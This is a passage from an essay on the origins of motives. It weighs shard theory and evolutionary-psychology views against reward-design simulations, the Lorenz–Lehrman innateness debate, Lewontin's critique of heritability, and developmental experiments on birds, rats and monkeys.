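The two subsystems communicate through learned predictors, which Byrnes calls "thought assessors". For example, the steering part can detect food on the tongue and signal that saliva was needed. A predictor in the learning part uses this signal to learn which thoughts tend to come before food. Eventually, reading a menu makes the mouth water. The steering part has no information about menus. It receives only the forecast that food is coming, which is enough to trigger salivation, a built-in response.

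Byrnes has extended this idea to social motives in work published since 2024. He proposes that the steering part has crude detectors for other people, based on cues such as faces and voices, and that predictors learn to anticipate when these detectors will respond. The predictors can then send the steering part a signal when someone is only thinking about another person. Other predictors, which have learned from the individual's own pains and pleasures, also respond to some extent to the thought of a friend's pain. When the two signals arrive together, built-in circuitry could make a friend's pain unpleasant and a friend's happiness rewarding. Byrnes calls this "sympathy reward". He also describes an "approval reward", which comes from thinking that other people are pleased with oneself.

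This would avoid Turner's difficulty, because the genes would never have to locate the concept of a friend. But it is a hypothesis, and nobody has fully traced the circuits involved. It also leaves much to explain. Byrnes himself calls it an important open question what kind of reward function could dispose someone to sympathise with authoritarianism.

Byrnes also disagrees with Pope and Turner about terminology, and would call most of what they describe "desires" rather than "values". He likes a brand of chocolate, the Charles River, his neighbour Dani and perhaps 5,000 other things, and obviously doesn't have a gene for each. Genes that affect taste probably contribute to his liking for chocolate, and a first kiss by the river would have made him like the river a little more. He also thinks more is built in than "a few" rewards. He guesses that a description of the built-in reward circuitry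 would take thousands of lines of computer-style code, against millions or billions for everything an adult wants.

A learned forecast can also differ from the reward that trained it. *Reward Function Design*, an essay about AI systems, explains that an agent of this kind usually judges its plans by its learned value estimates, not by the reward itself. Training makes the estimates closely match the reward in familiar situations, but the two diverge in unfamiliar ones. For example, an agent that has only had sweet juice from a pouch will plan to get the next pouch even if it contains vinegar.

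### Simulations in which selection chooses the reward

In the accounts of Pope, Turner and Byrnes, selection supplies the rewards. Simulations can show what sort of rewards selection would favour. *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) describes an early one. Each simulated creature had one small neural network that chose its actions and another that evaluated its situation. Evolution set the starting state of both networks, and learning then adjusted the first to favour actions that led to situations the second rated more highly. Populations that both evolved and learned survived longer than populations that did only one.

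Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made the comparison between reward and fitness more exact. Their agent lived on a grid of 36 squares with some internal walls. Food was in one corner and water in another, and these positions changed only between lives. Eating relieved the agent's hunger for one time step, and each step without hunger added one to its fitness. Drinking added nothing directly, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat, and after a drink the agent had a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

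The agent began with almost no preferences and learned by a version of the update rule, with a value estimate for each action in each situation. Its reward depended only on whether it was hungry and whether it was thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 ways of assigning rewards to the four combinations, gave agents lives of 75,000 steps in sampled environments, and measured their average fitness. The best assignment was:

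| State of the agent | Fitness gained in that step | Best reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The agent spent nearly all its time hungry, so the first two rows mattered most. In those rows, the reward was slightly lower, by 0.04, when the agent was thirsty, although thirst itself did not reduce fitness. Every reward function that did better than the best one based on fitness alone included a penalty for thirst. A larger penalty was not always better. Some agents were thirsty much less often but had lower fitness, because they spent too little time eating.

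Fitness itself wasn't the best reward because the agent had limited time to learn. An agent rewarded only for eating could in principle have learned the value of water, because water made later meals possible. But it would have had to happen upon water, then food, and then pass the value of the meal back through its estimates one step at a time. The thirst penalty gave an agent something to learn from as soon as it drank. With unlimited time, an agent would have needed this help less. The best reward therefore depends on the learner's limits as well as on what fitness requires.

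Negative rewards also helped by making the agent explore. Its value estimates all started near zero, so any action that led to a small penalty soon looked worse than one it hadn't tried. Singh and colleagues think the lack of such penalties is probably why agents did very badly when eating earned a positive reward and everything else earned zero.

The best reward function found also can't be worse than the best one based on fitness, because the search covered all the reward functions available to the agent, including those based on fitness. It will be better whenever some other reward helps the agent learn more effectively. For real animals the advantage is probably much larger, since the number of an animal's surviving grandchildren is known far too late to teach it anything.

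The group's second simulated world, described more fully in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), had two boxes that could contain food. In one condition the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did then could raise its fitness. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent a reward of −0.01 when a box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise. Opening boxes therefore brought the smallest penalty, and the agent spent the first half of its life learning to reach and open them. Anyone who watched only that half might have concluded that it opened boxes for fun. When food appeared, this agent could eat straight away, while an agent rewarded only for eating had to start learning at that point.

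Real animals also explore when it brings them nothing obvious. Singh and colleagues describe experiments in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar places instead of eating, and crossed electrified grids to do so. If animals valued exploration only because they had learned that it leads to food, they should lose interest once it no longer does, but they don't. Children also begin exploring too soon after birth to have learned it this way. Curiosity therefore seems to have its own built-in reward, which is evidence against views that limit built-in rewards to bodily needs such as hunger and thirst.

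We can't use the simulations to determine how many rewards real animals have, because Singh and colleagues decided in advance that a reward could depend on hunger, thirst and the state of the boxes, then searched the possibilities. They didn't simulate mutation and inheritance. A more recent simulation, *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024), lets rewards evolve as agents reproduce and die. Too much food stopped the evolution of rewards. Scarcer food, or food that moved from time to time, led to smaller rewards for movement. Rewards for foods that mattered less to the agents were also less stable than rewards for normal food. We should therefore expect selection to shape a reward closely only when getting it wrong substantially reduces survival or reproduction.

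### Miller's objections

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks that shard theory is close to the old view of the mind as a blank slate. His main evidence is that people's values are heritable. He cites a 2015 review of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, that found an average heritability of 49 per cent. He puts the heritability of political values at about 40 per cent. He also argues that the influence of genes often grows with age, whereas it should fade if genes supplied only a few crude rewards and people learned all their other motives from experience. The heritability of intelligence, for example, rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood.

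Pope replied that shard theory is about how genes influence values, not how much. His rough guess was that genes account for about half the variation in a typical trait. Byrnes said he would expect heritability to rise with age. Suppose Alice's genes give her a reward function that would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her, but she has a sheltered childhood and never hears of them. As an adult she meets more people, reads more books, and eventually comes across them. Her twin, with the same reward function, may come to the same ideas through different experiences. Byrnes added that the built-in rewards change as people mature, as sex drive does at puberty.

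These replies seem right. Heritability measures how much of the variation among people in a population is associated with variation in their genes, and we can't infer from it how any motive develops. Turner's example is mathematical skill, which is heritable although our ancestors can hardly have faced selection for it. Genes might affect it by changing how quickly some part of the brain learns.

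Miller also rejected the argument about what genes can point to. He wrote that genes don't have to "scan" a finished brain to build it, any more than they have to scan a finished heart. A genetic variant builds a slightly different brain, and spreads if that brain works better. Pope replied that nobody doubts this, and that the question is which mechanisms a variant could build, given that a built-in circuit has to work with concepts whose location can't be known in advance.

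Miller's better objection was that arguments of this sort start in the wrong place. An evolutionary psychologist first asks what problem a motive solved for our ancestors, and expects to find machinery suited to it. In kin detection, for example, Lieberman and colleagues propose that the brain responds to the sight of one's own mother caring for a newborn. A child has to learn who its mother is, so if they are right, the brain seems to have evolved some way to use a learned concept. Predictors like Byrnes's might make this possible, but someone would need to show which crude signal trains them. If each such motive needed its own signal, the list of built-in rewards would grow until it looked much like the one Tooby and colleagues proposed.

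### Which part evolution explains

If learning builds motives from built-in rewards, we can say fairly exactly what evolution and learning each contribute to a motive. Evolution explains the reward, and experience explains what the individual has come to want. A child finds sugar rewarding because of natural selection, but she wants juice from a pouch because of her own experience. A child who had grown up with honey and never seen a pouch would have the same reward but a different motive.

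How much selection explains depends on the motive. The reward for exploring is already close to what a curious animal goes after, so selection explains most of that motive. For the banker who longs for the sea, selection may explain only why food was rewarding to him when he was young and poor. To find out why he wants the sea and not the mountains, we would have to ask about his life, and taking away his hunger now would not change his longing.

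When the thirsty agent in the simulation heads for the north-east corner, Singh and colleagues can say that it responds to thirst because of the reward they selected, and goes to that corner because it has found water there throughout its life. With a person, we usually see only what they do, not the built-in rewards and learning behind it.

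## The view that development has no evolved share and learned share

Some psychologists and biologists conclude that a motive can't be divided into an evolved reward, present before learning starts, and a learned want built on top of it. In their view, genes and surroundings both act at every step of development, and it is a mistake to ask how much each contributed. Even a newborn's liking for sugar depends on taste cells, nerves and brain circuits that grew in the womb, and each step of that growth depended both on what the embryo had already become and on what surrounded it.

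### Why the label seemed to end the inquiry

Zing-Yang Kuo, a Chinese psychologist who had studied at Berkeley, argued for this view in the 1920s. He called the study of instincts "finished psychology", because once psychologists had labelled an act instinctive, they stopped looking for the early experiences that might have produced it. At first he still accepted a few "hereditary action units", small movements that appear early in life. When critics objected that these were instincts under another name, he dropped them too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by 1929 he thought that anyone who called a behaviour hereditary would have to find a fixed pattern of behaviour, the nerves and muscles that generate it, and a link from these to particular germ cells. Kuo doubted that any behaviour was fixed enough to meet the first requirement.

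These demands are too strict. A geneticist who finds that a mutation changes how mice behave has learned something about heredity without meeting every one of these demands. But Kuo's complaint about the label doesn't depend on them, and the American psychologist Daniel Lehrman repeated it in 1953 when he attacked Konrad Lorenz's theory of instinct. Lorenz used deprivation experiments to sort behaviour into innate and learned. Lehrman accepted that inexperienced animals often behave as others of their species do, but not that this made the behaviour innate. An animal raised alone still moves, eats, feels warmth and senses its own body, so the experiment shows only that the behaviour can develop without whatever the experimenter withheld. Lehrman cited Kuo's proposal that a chick's pecking develops from head movements that its heartbeat causes inside the egg. Whether or not Kuo was right,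 a researcher who had already decided that pecking was innate wouldn't think to look for such a cause.

Lehrman also rejected the usual compromise, that behaviour comes from an interaction between heredity and environment. In a passage that Dhein quotes in *In Defense of Instinct Concepts*, Lehrman wrote that the interaction is "between organism and environment", and that the organism is different at each stage. For example, a child reacts to broccoli with a tongue, nerves and memories that earlier development has already produced, so heredity never interacts with the environment on its own.

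Lorenz and Lehrman argued the matter in person in Paris in 1954, along with Theodore Schneirla, Lehrman's doctoral supervisor. Schneirla's paper and the discussion after it appeared in 1956, and Kohn (2024) reprinted the discussion in *A Discussion on Instinct, Paris, 1954*. Lorenz described flies that hatch without heads and still make the movements that would clean their eyes, and asked what evidence would persuade Schneirla to call any movement innate. He thought that the mixture of innate and learned ingredients in most behaviour did not show they were inseparable, just as a confusing litter of crossbred dogs does not refute Mendel's laws. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane compared genes to the flame that makes paper burn. Schneirla replied that an explanation of the burning must also consider the kind of paper, its preparation and the air. For him, "How behavior develops is the problem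 to solve", and although he did not deny the influence of heredity, he thought it was merged with other influences from the beginning of development.

Lehrman and Schneirla were right that "innate" does not name a developmental process. But selection and experience could still have effects that we can tell apart, and Lorenz took up this point in his reply.

### Lorenz's reply

In a 1965 book, Lorenz conceded that no behaviour as a whole is innate, because surroundings contribute to the development of all behaviour. But he thought Lehrman had not explained why behaviour usually suits an animal's surroundings. Lorenz described this fit as information about the surroundings, and he thought an animal could get it only through natural selection or its own learning. For him, the real question was which of the two had supplied the information. People get calluses on their palms because the skin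 there rubs against things. Ostriches hatch with calluses where their legs will later come under pressure. Since nothing has yet rubbed those places, Lorenz would say that the information came from selection among the ostrich's ancestors.

Browne, in *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information*, gives an example from the biologist Ernst Mayr. Male sticklebacks usually have red bellies, but in one stream system on Washington's Olympic Peninsula the males have been black for about 8,000 years. Females from these streams, given a choice between a black male and a red-bellied one, still chose the red one five times out of six. They could not have learned this preference from the males around them, so the explanation has to go back to ancestors whose suitable mates were red.

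Lorenz's question also has an answer in some mixed cases, such as kin detection. Selection may have supplied the information that children who grow up together are usually siblings, while each person's childhood supplies the information about which children they grew up with.

Critics found the reply insufficient, partly because it doesn't explain how any behaviour develops. Browne points out that Lorenz used "information" for several things: what past selection contributed, facts about past surroundings, and whatever genes do to build an animal. A cat's genes help to build teeth that slice meat, but they specify the teeth, not what the teeth are for. Similarly, a female stickleback's genes may help to build a brain that responds to red, but she doesn't know that her ancestors' mates were red. A biologist can infer facts about her ancestors from her preference, much as a geologist infers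 past events from layers of rock, but those facts are not stored in the fish and do not guide her development.

Lorenz also placed the information from selection in the genes, but selection can work through surroundings too. In many reptiles, the temperature of the egg determines the embryo's sex. Some parents build nests of rotting vegetation that keep the eggs within a suitable temperature range, and selection has shaped this nest-building. The nest's warmth is part of the embryo's environment, but it is there because of selection, as a gene might be.

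Another objection is that Lorenz counted experience only when it could teach the animal the behaviour in question. In *Developmental explanation and the ontogeny of birdsong*, Johnston argues that development may also depend on experiences that don't teach the behaviour. For example, a nestling hears its own calls and those of its siblings. These calls are not songs, but hearing them might tune its hearing and so affect which songs it learns later. Anyone who looks only for experiences that teach the behaviour will miss such effects and attribute to selection whatever those experiences can't explain.

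Senchuk (1986), in *How Not to Identify Innate Behaviors*, invented a case in which the evolved and learned sources of a behaviour can't be separated. Suppose that a chick embryo learns to peck at red spots on the inside of its shell, and so pecks at red seeds once it has hatched. Lorenz called an evolved device that teaches an animal in this way an "innate schoolmarm". Suppose also that the spots and the red seeds appear only within the same range of outside temperatures. The chick has then learned something useful about the outside world, partly from the outside world, through an arrangement that selection may have favoured. An experimenter who raised the hatchling without red objects and then offered it a red seed would conclude that the pecking was innate, but one who had prevented the spots from forming would see no pecking. No such chick is known, but the example shows that Lorenz's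 two sources need not be "entirely independent", as he claimed they were.

So Lorenz was asking a real question, about why a behaviour suits an animal's surroundings. In Tinbergen's scheme, that question concerns survival value and evolutionary history, whereas Lehrman was asking about development. Answering Lorenz's question doesn't show how much selection and experience each contributed to the behaviour.

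### Dividing variation is not dividing causes

Studies of heritability don't measure those proportions. The review of twin studies that Miller cited found an average heritability of 49 per cent, but this doesn't mean that genes produce about half of a typical trait, as the geneticist Richard Lewontin explained in 1974. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006), a reprint of that paper, begins by separating two problems. The first is finding which of two alternative causes produced a result, such as whether a patient's disorder comes from one rare gene variant or from many common ones acting together with the environment. That question can have a definite answer. The second is dividing the credit among causes that act together. If two men lay bricks, we can count each man's bricks to see who built more of the wall. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays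 the bricks, we can't find out by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks.

Researchers get round this by dividing up the variation in a population instead. The usual method, the analysis of variance, splits up each individual's distance from the population average:

Y − m = (G − m) + (E − m) + GE + ε

Here Y is the individual's score, m is the population average, G is the average for everyone with the same genes, and E is the average for everyone in the same environment. GE is the interaction, the part that remains when the separate effects of genes and environment don't add up, and ε is everything else, such as measurement error. The variance is the average squared distance of Y from m. Broad-sense heritability is the share of the variance that comes from the term G − m.

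Senchuk quotes a comparison from the psychologist Kurt Koffka. The strength of an electric current equals the voltage multiplied by how well the circuit conducts, and it would be unreasonable to ask how much of the current is due to each. Suppose that the strength of an animal's response is likewise g × e, where g represents its genes and e its surroundings. Suppose also that g and e can each be 1 or 3, and that all four combinations are equally common.

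| | e = 1 | e = 3 | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **g = 1** | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **g = 3** | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| **Average** | 2 | 6 | 4 |

The four responses differ from the average of 4 by 3, 1, 1 and 5. The squares of these are 9, 1, 1 and 25, so the variance is 36 ÷ 4, or 9. The averages for the two genotypes, 2 and 6, each differ from 4 by 2, so genes account for 2², or 4, of the 9 units. The environment also accounts for 4, and the interaction for the remaining 1. Genes therefore account for about 44% of the variance, the environment for 44% and the interaction for 11%.

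If e is instead 1 or 2, the responses are 1, 2, 3 and 6, with an average of 3 and a variance of 3.5. Genes account for 2.25 of the variance, the environment for 1 and the interaction for 0.25, or 64, 29 and 7 per cent. The share for genes has risen by 20 percentage points because the animals' surroundings became more alike. The mechanism is still g × e, and no animal's genes have changed. Lewontin calls such an analysis "local" because its result depends on which genes and environments are common in one population at one time.

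The shares also don't predict what would happen if one source of variation disappeared. If every animal in the first population had g = 3, the responses would be 3 and 9, and the variance would still be 9, although genes had accounted for 44 per cent of it. If every animal had g = 1, the responses would be 1 and 3, and the variance would fall to 1. Lewontin shows that removing a source of variation can even increase the total variance.

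A high heritability also doesn't mean a trait is hard to change. If e is 1 for every animal, all the variation is genetic and heritability is 100 per cent, but raising e to 3 for all of them would triple every response. Lewontin makes the same point about inherited disorders of metabolism, which would all be incurable if high heritability made a trait unchangeable.

Heritability also doesn't measure how much of a trait is evolved. If selection has given every animal g = 3, the heritability of the response is zero because no genetic differences remain, even though selection is the reason they all respond so strongly. Similarly, hardly anyone doubts that genes are involved in people having one head, but the number of heads doesn't vary, so there is no variation to attribute to genetic differences.

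Lewontin wanted scientists to study the *norm of reaction*, which is what each genotype produces in each environment. In the example, this is the rule g × e. Anyone who knows the rule can calculate the shares of variance for any population, but nobody can recover the rule from the shares. Finding the rule for a real trait is difficult. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's farming examples obscure this difficulty because they don't clearly separate effects from the measurable factors behind them. The example above supplies g and e, but a plant breeder may know that two varieties grow differently in two fields without knowing which genes or soil features are responsible.

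Northcott (2006) notes in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* that philosophers and biologists widely accept that it makes no sense to call genes or environment more responsible in a single case. He thinks that one factor may well be responsible for more of the variation in a population, but that the analysis of variance is a poor way to measure this.

### When a cause can have a share

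If one man lays 300 bricks of a wall and another lays 100, the first has laid three-quarters of it. The philosopher Elliott Sober asked in 1988 when we can divide responsibility among causes in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found that we can't do so for the genes and environment of a single organism. They don't contribute in a common unit, because no "height particles" come from each and add up to a person's height. Neither could produce any height alone, because a person needs both to develop at all.

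In the animal with a response of 9, g and e are both 3. Lowering either one alone to 1 would weaken the response by 6 units. Crediting each cause with the difference it made would therefore assign 12 units, more than the whole response.

If the rule were g + e, the differences would add up. Lowering either cause from 3 to 1 would weaken the response by 2 units, and lowering both would weaken it by 4. But we could divide only the difference between two responses this way, not the whole of either one. If a fertiliser adds 5 centimetres to every variety of corn, the effects of variety and fertiliser add up, but it doesn't follow that the rest of a plant's height came from its genes, because the plant also needed water and light. The bricklayers' shares make sense because either man could have built his part of the wall without the other.

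Comparing an organism with others gives a definite answer about how much of the variation among them is genetic, but the answer depends on the comparison. Sober made this point with an example about corn, simplified here. A plant is 10 units tall. One breeder compares its variety with a second and finds that the first grows to 10 units and the second to 5, whichever of two fertilisers they get, so all the variation is genetic. Another breeder compares its variety with a third and finds that both grow to 10 units with one of those fertilisers and 15 with a new one, so all the variation is environmental. The plant is the same in both comparisons, so neither result measures how much of its own height came from its genes.

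### The meanings of "innate"

The word "innate" seems to offer a way to describe a motive's origin without giving percentages. But when the philosopher Matteo Mameli and the biologist Patrick Bateson surveyed its uses in 2006, they found 26 candidate definitions. They rejected some because no trait fits them, such as "not acquired", and others because every trait does, such as "influenced by genes". More failed because they relied on notions as unclear as innateness itself. Eight remained. A trait might be innate because it:

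- appears reliably at a particular stage of life;
- is typical of the species;
- is an adaptation;
- is unaffected by certain changes in the environment while it develops;
- is unaffected by certain changes in the environment afterwards;
- develops abnormally if someone alters the environment in ways that the species' ancestors never met;
- could not change without harming the development of other traits;
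- comes neither from an abnormal environment nor from a mechanism that evolved to produce different traits in different conditions.

A trait can have some of these properties and lack others. The water flea's armour is an adaptation, but it comes from a mechanism that evolved to produce armour only when predators are around. Bateson's work on imprinting, in which young birds become attached to a parent, showed that a trait can appear early in life and still be highly sensitive to particular experiences. Mameli and Bateson therefore warn against inferring one property from another unless we know of a process that keeps them together. Among other philosophers, Nicholas Shea thinks that recent biology counts against there being such a process, while Muhammad Ali Khalidi thinks that the properties do cluster in psychology.

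People make these inferences easily. Paul Griffiths and colleagues gave descriptions of birdsong to people without scientific training. They tended to call a song innate if it was unaffected by the environment or typical of the species, and to a lesser degree if it served a purpose. Joshua Knobe and Richard Samuels later found that a small sample of scientists answered in much the same way. Their respondents were also less likely to call a behaviour innate if it was morally bad. They answered more systematically when they could see how the cases differed and had to justify their answers, so the confusion can be avoided.

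Some philosophers want to keep the word "innate" and give it one meaning. One proposal is that a trait is innate if it develops in the same way across a range of environments. But nearly everyone comes to believe that water quenches thirst and acquires the usual gut bacteria, and neither seems innate. Whether a trait counts as innate also depends on which environments are compared. A male cowbird's song depends less than a song sparrow's on hearing other males, but more than most sparrows' songs on how females respond, so it isn't more innate in any general sense. Elizabeth O'Neill suggests that scientists should always name the environments they mean, but once they do, the word "innate" adds little.

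Griffiths, Mameli and Bateson would rather stop using "innate" as a scientific term. Fiona Cowie would keep it because vague concepts can lead to good research, and she cites Noam Chomsky's work on how children acquire language. But nobody knows whether that research would have gone faster without the word, and the concept of instinct produced hundreds of works in the early twentieth century but little of lasting use. For motives, it seems better to name the specific property. "Selection favoured this fear" and "this fear is hard to unlearn" are both clear, and a person who accepts the first can still ask for evidence of the second.

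### What the defenders keep

Dhein argues that Lehrman's criticism applies only to research on development. A scientist can study how an adult toad's nervous system makes it shoot out its tongue at prey without asking how that system developed. In such work, "instinct" stands for a loose group of properties, such as running to completion once triggered or working independently of other processes. Finding one of these properties can suggest what to test next, though it doesn't prove that the others are present.

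Dhein's example is a model of how desert ants find their way home. The ants estimate how far they have walked both from the length and number of their strides and from how fast the scenery moves past their eyes. Wolf and colleagues proposed in 2018 that each estimate builds up in a separate memory and runs down as the ant walks back. When one memory reaches zero, the ant starts to search for its nest. Dhein traces four of the model's five hypotheses to properties associated with instinct. The exception is the hypothesis that the two memories influence the ant together, with different weights.

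This is a fair defence of a useful habit of thought, but it gives up the claim about development. The water in the model stands for memory the ant acquired on its walk, so "instinct" here doesn't separate what evolved from what the ant learned.

The birdsong researcher Peter Marler defended innateness in 2004 by describing an "instinct to learn". Many young songbirds must hear adults to sing normally, but they learn their own species' song more readily than others. Marler had earlier proposed that such a bird inherits a "template", a standard with which it compares the sounds it hears and makes. Johnston objects that a template has to develop too, and that researchers often took nestlings from the wild at five to ten days old, when they might already have heard their parents' calls. Still, Marler's phrase doesn't treat instinct and learning as opposites, because an animal can have an evolved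 readiness to learn one thing and not another. This readiness helps explain why the bird learns its species' song, but it doesn't mean that some fraction of the song is evolved.

The distinction is easiest to defend when it is applied to differences between individuals. Johnston complains that researchers often mistake evidence about a difference for evidence about a trait, but it may still be good evidence about the difference. If two animals in the first example both have e = 3, but one has g = 1 and the other has g = 3, their responses are 3 and 9. The whole difference of 6 is due to their genes, because nothing else about them differs, but neither response has a genetic share. The size of the difference also depends on the surroundings, since with e = 1 they would differ by only 2.

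Two children may likewise react differently to the same broccoli because only one has a working copy of the bitter-receptor gene TAS2R38. If they have the same copies and similar tastes, but one has already eaten broccoli eight times, the difference may be learned. We can also ask whether a child who refuses broccoli would still refuse it if her parents had served it every week. If she wouldn't, her experience explains why she now refuses it rather than accepts it. But she also needed working taste receptors to notice the bitterness, so we still couldn't say what fraction of her dislike she had learned.

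## What experiments show about built-in and learned contributions

Researchers can raise some animals without a particular experience and see whether a behaviour still appears. This approximates the impossible experiment of raising the same individual twice, once with the experience and once without. Such deprivation experiments can show what an animal needs in order to develop a particular motive, but they can't sort behaviour into innate and learned, as Lorenz hoped they would.

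### What withholding an experience can show

Johnston describes an experiment in which Kroodsma reared alder and willow flycatchers in isolation and found no difference between their songs and those of wild birds. A young flycatcher therefore doesn't need to copy an adult to develop its normal song. Kroodsma concluded that the songs were innate, but the experiment left other possibilities open. The birds could still hear themselves, so they may have needed practice. Flycatchers might also copy adults in the wild but develop the same song another way when no adult is around. The result also doesn't show whether selection favoured the song, or whether a different experience could change it.

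If an animal deprived of some experience fails to develop a behaviour, that experience need not be one that teaches the behaviour. Wallman covered or painted the toes of newly hatched chicks so that the chicks couldn't see their toes for two days. Chicks with normal visual experience readily peck at mealworms and eat them, but these chicks did not. Seeing their toes could hardly have taught them to eat worms.

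Besides limiting what an animal learns, deprivation can change the animal directly. In *Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior*, Zhao, Chae and colleagues (2025) found that isolation had such an effect in mice, and that the effect depended on sex and context.

The result may also depend on how closely researchers examine the behavior. An early study suggested that song sparrows raised in isolation develop normal song, but Kroodsma later found that the structure of their song differed from normal. Searcy and colleagues then played recordings to wild males defending their territories. The males responded more to the song of an isolated bird of their own species than to the normal song of another species, but they responded most to the normal song of their own species. Whether the isolated birds developed their species' song therefore depends on whether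 we compare it with another species' song or with the normal song of their own.

The three positions on where motives come from predict different results in such experiments. If selection supplied many specific motives, as Tooby and colleagues think, animals should often behave suitably without practice, or learn some useful lessons much more easily than others. If a few built-in rewards are enough, as shard theory holds, animals should start with crude signals and pursue particular goals only after being rewarded. Lehrman and his successors expect even very reliable behaviour to depend on experiences that nobody had thought relevant. They don't predict which experiences, so an experiment can hardly prove them wrong.

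### Ducklings and gull chicks

A newly hatched duckling approaches the maternal call of its own species rather than another's, even if it has never heard its mother. Gilbert Gottlieb suspected that it had learned something inside the egg. Duckling embryos start to call before they hatch, so an embryo in an isolated egg can still hear itself. Gottlieb therefore also silenced mallard embryos surgically. After hatching, these ducklings did not reliably prefer a mallard's call to a chicken's. Johnston reports that mallards and wood ducks develop the usual preference for their own species' call only if they have heard the calls of embryos or hatchlings.

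Of the three positions, the result best supports Lehrman's. An experimenter who had only isolated the eggs would have called the preference innate and missed that it depends on the duckling hearing its own voice. The result doesn't support shard theory, because no obvious reward follows the embryo's calls. Tooby and colleagues can accept it fairly easily, because almost every mallard embryo hears itself and so the preference still develops reliably. But the experiment undermines the common inference that a preference present at hatching doesn't depend on experience.

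Jack Hailman studied a behaviour in which reward probably matters more. Laughing gull chicks peck at a parent's bill and receive half-digested food. In *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head*, he counted chicks' pecks at coloured cardboard models, a method he took from Tinbergen and Perdeck's work on herring gulls. In *How an Instinct is Learned* (1969), he concluded that the behaviour is incomplete at hatching and that its normal development depends strongly on the chick's experience. The chick pecks before anyone has fed it, so food can't explain its first pecks. But food could train the later ones, because a peck can bring a meal only if it hits the bill.

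### Rats that must learn to look for water

In rats, early experience affects even the search for water when thirsty, which seems a much better candidate for a built-in motive. Dehydrated newborn rats readily swallow liquid that an experimenter puts into their mouths, according to the summary of a grant to the psychologist W. G. Hall on Grantome, a database of research grants. But Hall and colleagues found in *The Acquisition of an Appetite* (2000) that rats of about weaning age don't look for water when they are dehydrated, although older rats do. The search developed later if the researchers prevented early experience of dehydration, and a single pairing of water with dehydration could establish it.

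Myers and Hall (2001), in *Experience with Drinking While Dehydrated is Required for Weanling Rats*, narrowed the necessary experience to drinking while dehydrated. Changizi, McGehee and Hall (2002) reported in *Evidence that appetitive responses for dehydration and food-deprivation are learned* that the search for food when hungry also depends on experience. A rat that eats dry pellets beside a water bottle will probably drink while dehydrated on its first day of solid food. This may be why the search for water looked built in for so long.

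In the terms used here, the newborn rat has a tendency to swallow when dehydrated and later acquires the motive to find water. Its learning therefore starts from something fairly specific, tied to the state of its body. In *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, mice avoided whatever accompanied activity in their hunger neurons, and came to prefer flavours and places that accompanied a fall in that activity. Activating thirst neurons also made mice avoid the accompanying cues. A young rat might therefore begin with an unpleasant signal that water turns off, and learn from the relief what to look for. The best agents in Singh and colleagues' simulation learned about water in a similar way, from a small built-in penalty for being thirsty.

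This is the strongest result for shard theory, which predicts both the crude signal and the learned goal. It is a problem for the assumption that a motive so important to survival must be fully built in. Tooby and colleagues can reply that food and water still seem to have separate built-in signals, and that selection had no reason to supply a search that every rat learns from one drink. This reply is plausible, but it weakens the argument that important motives must be built in. If selection could leave the search for water to learning, we can't assume that it built in the other motives on their list.

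Experience continues to alter the hunger system after this first lesson, including the signal that drives the learning. *Lateral hypothalamus and eating*, a 2025 review, explains that a cue that predicts food quiets an animal's hunger neurons before it eats, but only after the animal has learned what the cue means. *Fat sensory cues in early life program central response to food* found a longer-lasting effect. In mice exposed to fat-related sensory cues early in life, the hunger neurons later responded less to dietary fat, a change usually seen in mice that have eaten a high-fat diet for a long time.

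### Lessons that animals learn selectively

Deprivation experiments test whether an animal needs an experience. Researchers can also test whether animals come prepared to learn one thing and not another, by giving them the same experience and varying what it is paired with. Tooby and colleagues cite two well-known studies of this kind as evidence that animals have knowledge they did not get from a general-purpose learning procedure.

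In an experiment reported in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning* (1966), John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water from a spout that set off a flash and a click at each lick. They then made some rats sick with X-rays or a drug and gave others electric shocks. When they later tested the flavour separately from the flash and click, the rats that had been sick avoided the flavour but kept drinking the "bright-noisy" water, and the shocked rats did the opposite.

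The rats must have been readier to connect flavour with sickness, and lights and noises with pain, because neither of two other explanations fits both groups. If flavour were easier to notice than a flash and a click, the shocked rats should have learned about flavour too. If sickness were a stronger punishment, the sick rats should have avoided both kinds of water.

But these rats were not newborns, so they might have learned from earlier meals that flavours predict what happens in the stomach. In *Selective Associations in One-Day-Old Rats*, Gemberling and Domjan (1982) found that day-old pups also learned to avoid a taste after sickness and a texture after shock, though they had had very little time to learn the pattern from meals. Experience in the womb could still have contributed.

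These results count against the old theory that an animal can connect any cue with any consequence equally well. They support Tooby and colleagues' claim that learning procedures have some content built in. They are also compatible with shard theory, because tastes and signals from the gut reach the brain along predictable routes. Genes could make connections between those routes easier to strengthen without specifying where the brain stores any learned concept. The built-in part might be a rough rule linking two senses to two kinds of harm, with no information about which foods are poisonous.

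Susan Mineka, Michael Cook and colleagues studied how monkeys learn to fear snakes in particular. Monkeys reared in the wild are usually afraid of snakes, but their laboratory-reared offspring are not. In *Observational Conditioning of Snake Fear in Rhesus Monkeys* (1984), six such offspring watched their parents react fearfully to real and toy snakes. Five became strongly afraid, and the fear hadn't noticeably weakened three months later. The offspring had grown up with these parents without acquiring the fear, so having fearful parents was not enough, and they had to see their parents react to a snake.

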